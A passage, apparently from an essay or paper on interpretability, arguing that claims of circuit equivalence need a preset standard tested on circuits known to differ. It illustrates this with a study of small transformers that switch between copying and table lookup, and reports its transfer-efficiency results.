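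The best reply to the objection is to fix the standard before making the comparison and to show that circuits can fail it. The researcher would specify the prompts, the outputs that have to match, the interventions and the minimum level of agreement, then try the test on circuits known to differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this with small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation had already confirmed that copying and table lookup relied on different components in six of the networks.

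All six networks met the study's preset criteria for detecting a difference. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between repeated searches. Transfer efficiency was −6% between the two rules, compared with 81% to 97% between word frequencies. With a minimum of 50% set beforehand, the circuits for different word frequencies would have counted as equivalent and those for different rules would not. A minimum chosen afterwards could have been set low enough for both to count.
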